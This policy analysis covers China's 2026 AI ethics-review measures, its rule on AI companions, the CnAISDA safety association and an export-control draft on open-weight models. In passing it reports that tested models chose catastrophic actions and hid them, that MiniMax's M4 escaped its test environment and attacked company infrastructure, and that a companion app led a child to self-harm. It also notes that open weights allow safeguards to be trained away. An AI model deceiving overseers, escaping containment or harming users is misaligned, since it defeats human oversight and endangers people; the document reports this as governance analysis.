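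The conflict-of-interest rule in the final text bars a service centre from reviewing its own earlier decision. Article 23 of the draft already let authorities entrust second reviews to a service centre, but the draft did not include this restriction. The final text does not prohibit a centre from advising a company on its application and then reviewing the same project.

For frontier risk, the change to the risk assessment matters more than either of these. Under the draft, applicants had to consider how others might misuse or abuse the technology, which for a powerful model would include cyberattacks and weapons. Under the final text, they have to consider only its expected application. A committee can still raise misuse, since it must weigh a project's risks against its benefits, but the applicant no longer has to address it. Concordia AI, which judged the final text largely in line with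 the draft, does not mention this change.

### The industry ministry's stake in reviews

The measures create work that the MIIT's own institutes are well placed to do. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute have both announced plans for standards to support the measures. Concordia AI reports that the standards will cover risk assessment, committees, service centres, review procedures and the skills that reviewers need.

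CAICT also wants to carry out reviews. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that CAICT's ethics research centre planned to speed up work in the second half of 2026 on a service centre that would review projects and advise companies. CAICT could therefore help write a standard, advise a company on how to meet it and then judge whether the company had done so.

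Supervision may not remove this conflict. A service centre answers to a local authority or the relevant ministry, which for CAICT would presumably be the MIIT. Companies can also choose which centre to hire, so a centre that rejected many projects might lose customers. But a small company is unlikely to have its own experts on AI risk, and a specialist centre may review its projects more competently than an improvised committee.

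The MIIT began testing the system soon after it issued the measures. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* describes a pilot that ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026 in cities nominated by their provinces. The plan called for review centres, a database of risk cases, more than five standards and at least three second reviews. Successful regions would receive recognition and preferential funding. In August the ministry confirmed that it was organising reviews in several cities, according to The Beijing News.

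The funding gives cities a reason to set up committees and complete reviews, but it does not necessarily reward them for stopping a dangerous project. Three is too few second reviews to show how outside experts would treat a wide range of AI systems.

### Why the duty became firmer

Neither the 2022 opinions nor the 2023 measures excused AI organisations that lacked resources, so the MIIT softened the duty when its draft added that exception. The final wording of Article 9 removed it. On its own, the final wording seems to contradict the prediction that economic ministries weaken costly duties, but the sequence of texts suggests that the industry ministry first behaved as predicted and then either changed its mind or gave way.

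The agencies' lower rank could explain the reversal. A notice from ten agencies can hardly loosen a duty that the party leadership and the State Council have already set out, and a legal reviewer could have spotted the inconsistency without pressure from another ministry. MOST, which signed the final text, also had reason to defend its 2023 rule. No published account shows who asked for the deletion.

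The MIIT had less reason to resist this duty than one that served only the CAC, because more compulsory reviews mean more demand for its institutes' standards and services. Most of the clauses that support the institutes' work were already in the draft, so they show the MIIT's interest but are weak evidence of a bargain struck after August 2025. The new permission for centres to carry out second reviews is better evidence, although the draft had implied it.

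Companies can also meet the duty fairly cheaply. They can review their own projects, use the short procedure for minor risks or share the results of a joint project. The MIIT's science and technology department stressed in its official explanation of the measures that support services would lower compliance costs and that an exemption from the second review would reduce companies' burden. An industry ministry may well accept a firmer duty when it runs the system itself and can keep compliance costs low.

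### Whether the review reaches dangerous research

The measures can apply to a model that a company never releases. The project in the earlier example, a model that finds unknown software flaws and gives expert help with pathogens, would need an ethics review before any release because it could threaten life, health and public order. The committee could reject the plan or stop the work later. Under the 2023 measures, which still fill gaps in the AI rules, authorities can punish an organisation that starts without the required approval.

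How much protection ethics review gives depends mainly on the company's own committee. The 2023 measures require at least seven members, some from outside the organisation, and the company must let the committee work independently. But the company chooses and funds it. Neither set of measures requires the committee to test a model's capabilities or lists any that should lead to rejection.

Another difficulty is that a committee examines a plan before the developer has trained the model, when the model's eventual capabilities may be unknown. The project head must promptly report changes in risk, but if no one reports a change, the committee might not review the project again for a year.

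The company in the example could probably avoid the second review, because the AI list includes neither advice on pathogens nor finding software flaws. The item on autonomous decisions might cover an agent that controlled laboratory equipment, but not a model that only answered questions. MOST's 2023 list covers the creation of new species with major effects on health, so an experiment to build such an organism would need review by outside experts, but the AI model that helped design it might not.

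Article 26 also exempts some released systems from the second review, which outside experts conduct. Companies can skip it if the regulator already requires them to register or file a recommendation, deepfake or generative AI service and checks ethics as part of that process. This avoids duplication and protects the CAC's filing system from a rival approval process. But the CAC's compulsory test is mostly about content, so it is a poor substitute for reviewing dangerous capabilities. The measures do not require companies to submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs writes that companies must do so.

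### Whether "ethics" includes frontier risk

The controllability part of the review comes close to addressing loss of control. The committee asks whether people can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operation, and whether the system can cope with extreme situations. It also checks for plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies. A committee that took these questions seriously could ask whether a model might resist shutdown.

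Some experts close to the MIIT already define ethics this broadly. In an April 2025 study, the China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute under the ministry, listed loss of control as one of five ethical risks of AI, along with violations of rights, discrimination, social harm and unclear responsibility. An expert from the China Electronics Standardization Institute was among the advisers on a July 2026 report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University on ethical responses to the risks of superintelligence.

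Official descriptions of the reviews are narrower. The MIIT's explanation gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as its examples of growing risks. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentions discrimination and emotional dependence. Committees are most likely to look for these problems, since they have official examples of them and, for discrimination, established tests.

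Ethics rules can set technical tests when officials want them to. In August 2026 the science ministry published guidelines on AI for medical imaging, written by a subcommittee of the national ethics commission. Science and Technology Daily reports that the guidelines call for adequate accuracy and for repeated tests on different equipment, in different hospitals and with different groups of patients. The general AI measures set no comparable tests for cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control.

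The MIIT and the MOST could fill part of this gap without a new law. They can change the list for second reviews when they see a need, and the MIIT's pilot was meant to inform such changes. If they added models that could substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks, outside experts would review those models before release, unless Article 26 exempted the project. Those experts would still need test methods, which the planned standards could supply.

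## The 2026 rule on AI companions

Officials give emotional dependence as one example of what ethics reviews should catch. It is also the subject of a binding rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. The rule covers AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative and keep up a relationship with the user. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The final version is easier for companies to follow than the draft in most respects, but it bans virtual partners for minors and adds fines.

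### Why the CAC took up companions

In June 2025 Chinese state media reported that Zhumengdao, a companion chat app, had led a 10-year-old girl to harm herself, and the authorities summoned the company. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), law scholars at Xiamen University, cite this case alongside the death of a 14-year-old American who had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI.

The draft came with an official commentary by Li Qiangzhi of CAICT, an MIIT institute. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises it. Li listed risks to privacy, ethics and safety, but also noted that the State Council's AI+ plan calls for faster development of companion AI. An MIIT expert was thus publicly explaining the rule more than three months before the ministry signed it.

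The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from content controls to a broader range of social harms. When the final rule appeared, a CAC official expressed concern about users' mental well-being, according to China's international state broadcaster, CGTN (2026). Roeingh (2026) reports in *Love, Simulated* that some observers suspect the rule is also a response to China's falling birth rate, since virtual partners might replace real ones.

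### What changed

The table compares the CAC's Chinese draft with the final text in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. The last column is an inference.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction with a human-like AI (Art. 2) | Only "continuous" emotional interaction; excludes customer service, question answering, work, study and research tools that lack it (Art. 2) | Makers of general chatbots |
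| General aim | Includes preventing "abuse and loss of control" (Art. 3) | Phrase removed; equal weight for development and security added (Art. 3) | NDRC, MIIT |
| Promotion | Wider use encouraged if providers fully demonstrate safety and reliability (Art. 6) | Condition removed; state support for algorithms, chips and standards; child care among the encouraged uses (Art. 6) | NDRC, MIIT, companies |
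| Suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation (Art. 11) | Provider takes "necessary measures", such as offering help (Art. 13) | Companies |
| Dependence | Must not be a design goal (Art. 9) | Also bans excessive catering to users that makes them dependent (Arts. 8, 10) | Users |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent (Art. 12) | Banned (Art. 14) | Minors |
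| Other companions for minors | Guardian's consent for all under 18 (Art. 12) | Consent only for those under 14 (Art. 14) | Companies, older teenagers |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives (Art. 13) | Ban removed (Art. 15) | Companies |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent needed (Art. 15) | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information (Art. 16) | Companies |
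| Summoning company heads | CAC and unnamed departments (Art. 28) | Names CAC, NDRC, MIIT and MPS (Art. 29) | NDRC, MIIT, MPS |
| Fines where other laws set none | None (Art. 29) | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers (Art. 30) | Regulators |

The narrower scope settled the main uncertainty in the draft. Carnegie had written that the rule's burden would depend on whether it covered only companions or almost all chatbots. Four days after the draft appeared, lawyers at Han Kun had asked whether it excluded conversations that only conveyed knowledge. The final text excludes them, but it doesn't define "continuous emotional interaction", so it could be read to either cover or exclude a study assistant that a lonely student treats as a friend.

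Concordia AI concludes that the final version softened the rule overall but strengthened child protection. Protection did become stronger on intimate relationships. The draft would have let a 16-year-old have a virtual boyfriend if a parent agreed, but the final version prohibits this even with a parent's consent. The final text also bans content that might lead minors to copy dangerous behaviour, and it requires the controls in minors' modes to suit different ages.

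In other respects, minors lost protection. The same 16-year-old can now use a companion that plays a friend or tutor without asking a parent. Parents also lost the draft's explicit right to have a child's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had criticised that right in December, giving the example of a parent who erases several years of a teenager's conversations against the teenager's wishes. The change may therefore reflect respect for older teenagers as well as concern about companies' costs.

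The 2026 rule restored a protection for adults that the agencies had removed in the 2023 rule on generative AI, under which the duty to prevent addiction covered only minors. The new ban on excessive catering applies to users of any age and covers how a system behaves over time rather than particular forbidden sentences. The final rule also kept the draft's reminder after two hours of continuous use, but changed it from telling users to pause to telling them to watch the time.

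### Matching the changes to the signatories

The NDRC, the MIIT, the MPS and the market regulator, SAMR, signed the final rule with the CAC, in that order. The new Article 6 fits the work of the NDRC and the MIIT. Its support for chips, algorithms and standards falls within the MIIT's work, and its support for wider use of AI in care and culture serves the NDRC's AI+ programme.

Article 29 is better evidence of bargaining. It names the NDRC among the agencies that may summon a company's legal representative after a safety incident. Companies had no reason to want the NDRC, an economic planning agency, added to the list. The final text makes explicit a power that the NDRC might already have had under the draft's phrase "relevant departments". It also requires provincial internet regulators to share companies' safety assessments with other departments, which the draft did not.

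The evidence of police influence on the rule is mixed. The final text drops an explicit duty to have a system against telecoms fraud, although such clauses had appeared in earlier rules that the MPS signed. But it adds a duty to intervene and contact someone close to any user who is suffering a serious financial loss. The draft required providers to alert a contact about threats to property only for older users.

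SAMR's influence on the text is harder to identify. The ban on manipulating users into unreasonable decisions fits its consumer protection work, but that ban was already in the draft, and the articles on summonses and penalties do not name SAMR.

### A user who expresses suicidal intent

Suppose a 30-year-old woman has talked to a companion app every evening for months. One night she writes that she intends to end her life. The table shows how each text applies to her case.

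| Stage | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Providers must collect an emergency contact only from minors and older users | Providers must ask all users for their age and a guardian or emergency contact |
| She seems very distressed | Provider assesses her emotions and dependence, and intervenes | The chatbot calms her and encourages her to seek help |
| She states her intention | A person takes over the conversation | Provider intervenes with help or other necessary measures |
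| Outside contact | Provider contacts her guardian or emergency contact | Same duty |
| Afterwards | Provider might have to restrict her account and report her case to the authorities | No duty to report users |
| Provider does nothing and she is harmed | Warning, order to correct, suspension | The same, plus a fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The draft would have required the company to give the user a human to talk to. Under the final text, the company could apparently meet its duty with an automated message offering help and a call to the user's emergency contact. A regulator could interpret the word "necessary" as requiring a human in a severe case, but the article does not explicitly require one.

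The final text is also better for her because the company is more likely to have someone to call. The draft did not require it to ask a 30-year-old for a contact. She also no longer risks losing her account for disclosing her feelings. The draft told providers to restrict and report users with "major safety hazards", a duty that Han Kun's lawyers said depended heavily on how regulators interpreted the phrase. In the final version, the duty applies to major risks in the service itself.

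It is unclear how much safety the human takeover would have added, because the draft did not require staff to be trained or to respond within a set time. An untrained moderator who joined after 20 minutes might have helped less than an immediate, well-designed automated reply, while a trained counsellor might have helped much more.

### Which duties survived

One explanation is that a safety duty survives bargaining when the harm is visible, the victims attract sympathy and an agency is already responsible for the issue. Protecting children meets all three conditions. The Zhumengdao case had been national news, and an agency that objected to the ban on virtual partners would have had to defend selling them to children. The CAC also had a firm legal basis in a State Council regulation on protecting minors online.

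Older people are a harder case for this explanation. They attract sympathy too, and the harm to them can be just as visible. Roeingh describes an 84-year-old woman in Hubei province who fell in love with an AI character, talked to it for ten hours a day and wrote it love letters. Yet the agencies removed the ban on imitating older users' relatives. None of the five signatories is mainly responsible for the care of older people, so the third condition may have been decisive. Economic policy also worked against the ban, because both versions of the rule encourage companionship for the elderly.

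Dong and Wang point out that the rule sorts users by age but gives no special protection to adults with mental illness, who may be at greater risk than most. They propose a risk assessment before a user can start the most immersive features. No health agency signed the rule, and neither version contains such a safeguard.

Concordia AI offers a simpler explanation, that the final version dropped requirements companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* similarly calls the changes pragmatic. This explanation fits the human takeover requirement well. If one in 10,000 users of an app with 100 million monthly users expressed suicidal intent, its staff would have to take over 10,000 conversations a month. The explanation also fits the rule on training data. Most Chinese chatbots train on conversations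 unless the user opts out, and Geopolitechs had warned that requiring separate consent would make such data almost impossible to obtain.

Practicality cannot explain the whole pattern, however. The agencies removed a ban for older users but added one for minors, though both require providers to identify users' ages and block certain characters. They also added fines and made companies collect emergency contacts from everyone. If the agencies had wanted only to spare companies difficult work, they would probably not have added a ban that depends on reliable age checks.

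The two explanations work best together. Duties seem to have kept their aim where the harm was visible and an agency was in charge, while cost determined the method. Providers must still intervene when a user is suicidal, but they can choose a cheaper way of doing so. The agencies dropped the general aim of preventing "abuse and loss of control", which had no particular victim and no specific duty attached to it. In this rule the phrase probably meant companion services getting out of control, so its removal is weak evidence of how the agencies view frontier risk.

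### Since 15 July 2026

The largest companies responded to the rule by closing the features it covered. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Tencent shut down Yuanbao's customised characters on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba did the same around 15 July for Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. All three companies kept their general assistants. The rule did not require them to stop serving adults, but its scope was vague, so closure was the safer choice for companies whose main business was not AI companions.

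Users had about ten days' notice. Some had modelled characters on dead relatives or partners, and mourned the characters on the social platform Rednote. Some parents of young users were relieved. Doubao gave its users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, ByteDance's dedicated companion app.

Maoxiang shows how much the protection of minors depends on age checks. Its privacy policy, updated on the day the rule took effect, says only that the app "may" require age verification. Beijing Daily found just four characters in the app's minors' mode: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a classical Chinese tutor. But a child can avoid the mode by registering with an adult's phone or identity number. Before the rule took effect, a state media commentary on the ban in April had complained that existing minors' modes were often a formality that teenagers could easily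 get around.

Smaller companion apps kept running, so users who lost a character on Doubao or Qwen may have moved to companies with fewer staff and weaker safeguards. Regulators have ways to reach those apps. Every provider, whatever its size, must submit a safety assessment when it launches a companion service, and app stores must check for the assessment before listing the app. The CAC also opened a public platform for complaints about AI in June, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Neither Just Security nor Roeingh, writing in October, reports a fine under the new rule or any figures on how often providers have intervened in a crisis.

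## The contest over a Chinese AI safety institute

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced AI and, in some countries, tests models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Some of China's best-known AI scientists wanted one too, and in 2024 several Chinese bodies competed to host it. The contest ended in February 2025 with a league of eight existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It has no known power over AI companies. Seven weeks earlier, an industry alliance tied to the MIIT had collected safety promises from 17 of those companies.

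### Why experts pressed for an institute

The idea of an AI safety institute reached China through international meetings. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to the summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. China sent a vice-minister of science and signed a declaration that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm.

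At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, by Elmgren and Guest, reports that the scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for one that July. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. Yao was concerned about frontier risk, and told a Shanghai audience the same month that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

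The party's Third Plenum, also in July, let supporters present an institute as a way to carry out a party decision. The plenum's decision grouped AI safety with biological security and natural disasters, and the official English translation used "safety" where some earlier documents had "security", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China: 2024 in Review* points out.

Their second argument was that China would need an institute to join an international network. That November, the United States was due to host government institutes from several countries in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Sheehan writes that foreign policy contacts told China it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation, but he cites no document. The organisers did not apply such a condition to everyone, since they invited Kenya and Australia, which had no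 institute at the time. Still, the argument could persuade officials who cared more about China's place in global governance than about loss of control.

It did not persuade them in time. The network began with ten members and without China, although some Chinese experts attended individual sessions. Elmgren and Guest suggest two reasons for the delay besides rivalry at home: copying a British and American model did not suit China's ambition to lead, and founding an institute only to be refused entry to the network would have been embarrassing.

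### The competition to host it

Cities were visibly competing. Shanghai launched a local safety body in July 2024, and Beijing launched its Institute of AI Safety and Governance in September. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI", using the usual abbreviation for a national institute, and hosted a meeting with its British counterpart in October. Its director, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already shown a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is the exact meaning of CnAISDA's Chinese name.

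Evidence of rivalry between ministries comes from interviews and private conversations. In November 2024 Elmgren and Guest wrote only that there "may" be manoeuvring inside the party and state over the institute's location, staff and goals. Sheehan was later told that parts of the bureaucracy had competed through the late summer and autumn to own it, but he names none of them. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, also describe rival bids and a debate over who would lead it, but cite no document. At least three agencies had a plausible claim. MOST had represented China at the Bletchley summit, MIIT had CAICT, which did testing work, and the CAC already decided which chatbots could be released to the public.

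CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council, introduced it as China's equivalent of a safety institute, according to the organisers' account, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Institute for AI International Governance, 2025). Xue had chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, so the association offered a new way to advance that text's concern for human control. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (DigiChina, 2025) notes that the member list omitted both the Beijing and the Shanghai safety bodies. Zeng did not lose completely, because the association's website features him among its experts.

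### The eight members

The table draws on Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024), Singer and colleagues and Concordia AI.

| Member | Ties | Testing or related research |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | MIIT | Tests models for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and apparently for AI that demands rights |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | MIIT | No known tests of frontier models |
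| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Tests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and for manipulation |
| Beijing Academy of AI | State-backed laboratory | Safety tests, including adversarial testing with Singapore; hosts international dialogues |
| Institute of Automation | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on AI ethics and safety; Zeng's separate Beijing institute appears to test Chinese models |
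| Tsinghua University | University; the association's contact address | Safety benchmarks and automated tests of frontier models |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed; led by Yao | Joint work with Tsinghua on deception by AI agents |
| Peking University | University | Research on keeping AI aligned with human values |

Some of this work deals with frontier risk far more directly than China's compulsory chatbot test. In a March 2025 study, researchers at Tsinghua and the Qi Zhi Institute tested 12 leading models on 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many models chose catastrophic actions without malicious instructions and then tried to hide them. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous.

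In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Chinese researchers could therefore adopt foreign methods without belonging to the network.

CCID is an unusual member because it supports industry associations and has done little work on frontier AI. Singer and colleagues therefore think it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent development interests.

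No CAC body is on the list, although TC260 writes the test that chatbots must pass. The CAC may have lost the contest or stayed out of it. Its absence could also reflect the association's diplomatic purpose, since Elmgren and Guest had described the CAC as influential but poorly suited to working with foreigners.

### How strong the link to the NDRC is

Sheehan writes that he and others "were told" the association is under the NDRC, though it is not formally part of the government. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues had described NDRC support as only a possibility. Sheehan commented on drafts of their paper, so the two accounts may rely on the same informants.

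Public evidence also supports this. Huo Fupeng, head of the NDRC's centre for innovation-driven development, spoke at the association's main session in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to a CAICT announcement reposted by the security news site Secrss. AI Frontiers reports that an NDRC official publicly confirmed the government's backing. In March 2025, the NDRC's annual work report had for the first time mentioned building safety and ethics into AI research. None of this proves that the NDRC supervises the association.

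If it does, the choice makes sense as a way to settle a dispute. The NDRC already coordinated AI policy informally and ran no AI testing system of its own, so the MIIT, the MOST and the CAC could each accept it more easily than they could accept one another. But an agency that measures success by economic growth would then do the main job of China's contact point on catastrophic risk.

### The industry commitments of December 2024

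On 24 December 2024, before the contest was settled, the AI Industry Alliance published commitments signed by 17 companies. The MIIT guides the alliance, and CAICT, an MIIT institute, serves as its secretariat. The commitments have six parts, covering safety teams, model tests, data, infrastructure, transparency and frontier research (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024). Companies promise to test models before release, giving priority to uses such as education, health care, finance and law. The promise that comes closest to addressing loss of control is to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

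The commitments resemble those that mostly Western companies had made at the Seoul summit that May, but omit the central promise to define levels of risk that a model must not exceed and to plan what to do if one did. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that such red lines may have looked too restrictive while the government was promoting AI for growth. He also argues that the commitments could foreshadow regulation, because the alliance's earlier work on algorithms and deepfakes contributed to the rules of 2021 and 2022.

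In July 2025 CAICT led a revision of the commitments, published under CnAISDA's name. It added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and the sixth now includes guarding against misuse in "high-risk scenarios". The revision also dropped the phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents, so AI Frontiers' description of it as placing slightly more emphasis on frontier risk is true only of misuse. TC260, by contrast, made preventing loss of control a principle of its framework that September.

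AI Frontiers also considers DeepSeek's absence from this second round significant. The absence is weak evidence of a retreat, because CAICT's announcement presents the association's members as the authors and lists no company as a new signatory.

The companies' record on disclosure since then is poor. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 percent), and only nine models had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Seven of the nine developers were among the 17 signatories, counting ByteDance through its cloud business. These figures do not show that the companies violated their commitments, because many of the models came out before December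 2024, companies may have tested in private, and the commitments require them to disclose risks and limitations but not test results.

Two signatories have recently gone further. Around the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). MiniMax withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the public version. No public evidence connects either decision to CAICT or CnAISDA, and both companies had commercial and legal reasons to be careful with such models.

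### What a coalition settles and what it gives up

The coalition settled the dispute over who would be China's AI safety institute by letting every member share the title. CAICT kept its tests and its ties to companies, the Shanghai laboratory kept its research, and Tsinghua became the point of contact for foreign visitors. No member had to hand over staff or take orders from another. Singer and colleagues write that the government thus avoided having to "pick winners". This is the tactic Lampton described of giving everyone "a little something".

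China may have chosen a coalition partly for speed, and not only because of rivalry between agencies. A coalition is quicker to set up than a new agency, and China had already missed the San Francisco meeting and had a summit in Paris approaching. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations.

The drawback is that nobody has the job of testing a particular model for a particular danger. If CAICT judged a model safe and the Shanghai laboratory disagreed, the association would have no evident authority to decide between them. As of October 2025, the association had no budget or dedicated staff of its own, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time employees.

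The association also cannot require a company to hand over a model. The British institute relied on developers' consent at first too, but it had people to test what they gave it. CnAISDA's members can examine any Chinese model whose parameters are public, which includes many of the best ones, but only after release. That may be too late. In MiniMax's own tests, for example, its M4 model found ways to break out of its test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. Outsiders learned this because MiniMax chose to tell them. The abilities it withheld are available only to a few Chinese research institutions that it approves, so a CnAISDA member would need the company's permission to test them.

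### A home for expertise or a shopfront

Those who see the association as a durable home for frontier expertise can point out that it gave a public platform to scientists who had warned about catastrophe for years. Singer and colleagues think that Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, may reflect the association's influence. This is hard to establish because the government had already added AI safety to the risks monitored under its national emergency plan that February, and TC260's experts were working on the same subject.

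The association has also lasted, and on 18 July 2026 it held a closed meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, which the Institute for AI International Governance describes in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao named misuse, long-term loss of control and the erosion of human thinking as the main risks, and presented his team's automated tests. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scale for rating how well an organisation manages AI safety. The technical work was substantial, but it was the members' own and would probably have continued without the association.

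The same meeting supports the view that CnAISDA is mainly a shopfront for foreign audiences. Its more than 70 participants included embassy officials and delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and much of the programme concerned international recognition of standards. In 2025 the association's website existed only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

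Meanwhile, other bodies took on the domestic work. The MIIT assigned its 2026 safety benchmark to a centre outside the association, and TC260 created its own working group on AI safety. According to Sheehan, the Ministry of State Security takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the ministry's head wants a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks built quickly. An institute with a clear national mandate would have been the natural choice for at least some of these tasks.

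CnAISDA also no longer handles China's AI diplomacy alone. On 16 July 2026 China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 28 other countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The next day the NDRC published an international action plan that includes cooperation on safety governance, according to Lexis China's summary, *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). The group that China had hoped to join has changed too. The United States renamed its institute in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", three months after it put the Beijing Academy of AI on a trade blacklist.

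On balance, CnAISDA is better described as a shopfront for its members' expertise, which is real. Sheehan's 2026 advice to American officials supports this view. He recommends the CAC for talks on mandatory testing of frontier models and suggests that the NDRC lead the Chinese delegation. He does not propose CnAISDA as the lead counterpart on any subject, even though China created it to speak to foreign safety institutes.

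## Open-weight models and the 2026 export-control draft

Once a developer publishes the parameters of an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw them, so safety tests are most useful before release. Several leading Chinese AI companies compete by publishing their models, so limits on release could hurt them more than most other safety rules would. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict the export of very large models but allow developers to publish them with almost no delay.

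### Why nobody can recall a published model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users, fix faults or switch the model off. It loses these powers over any copy that someone else downloads. It can publish a safer version later, but cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one.

Safeguards are also weaker in a published model. Some are filters that check requests and answers on the company's servers, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Others rely on training the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the parameters can change that behavior through further training, which costs far less than building the model.

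Open release lets independent researchers examine a model and lets businesses adapt it without sending their data to the developer. Releasing a model no more capable than existing open ones also gives attackers little that is new, but this is less reassuring as Chinese models improve. In *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported in July that policy analysts expected a regulatory shift because models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were rapidly approaching the frontier.

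In his Shanghai speech that month, Xi called for open source in the first of four points and for security and controllability in the second, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Some observers quoted only the first point. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

### What the agencies have at stake

The NDRC has a stake in frequent releases because it counts downloads of Chinese open models as an economic success. Four days after the export draft appeared, an NDRC official cited a total of more than 10 billion downloads. The figure measures the models' reach but not their safety, or even their number of users, since one user can download many models.

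The CAC's interests are more divided. The framework written under its guidance warns that users can strip safeguards from open models, but the agency's main binding rule on generative AI regulates services offered to the public in mainland China. That rule gives the CAC no clear power over a company that only publishes model weights.

Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law allows MOFCOM, together with other State Council departments, to list technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. MOFCOM and the MOST have revised the list several times since 2001. The MOST therefore helps decide which models need a licence, although its part in domestic AI regulation had become largely indirect. Neither the CAC nor the NDRC issued the draft.

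The NDRC was nevertheless involved earlier. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June 2026 that MOFCOM led and the NDRC took part in. The companies consulted included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

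### What the draft covers

MOFCOM's announcement *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposes adding 40 technologies to the export list. Of these, 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the technologies and restrict the export of the other 26.

The prohibited AI technologies include systems that generate and alter malicious code. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists two others: large models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

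Restricted technologies need an export licence. They include AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws, according to Xinhua, and models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Size is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model with better training can be more capable than a larger one.

The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. For new open-source releases, MOFCOM promises an automatic licence, which in most cases lets a company export as soon as it declares the release. The same treatment applies to Chinese companies that build their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there, carry out joint research with foreign resources or help to write international standards.

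The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model, based on the ministry's published answers to journalists. The last column is inferred from how each kind of release works.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft | What the developer can do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Online, through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls | Monitor use, block users, repair or withdraw the model |
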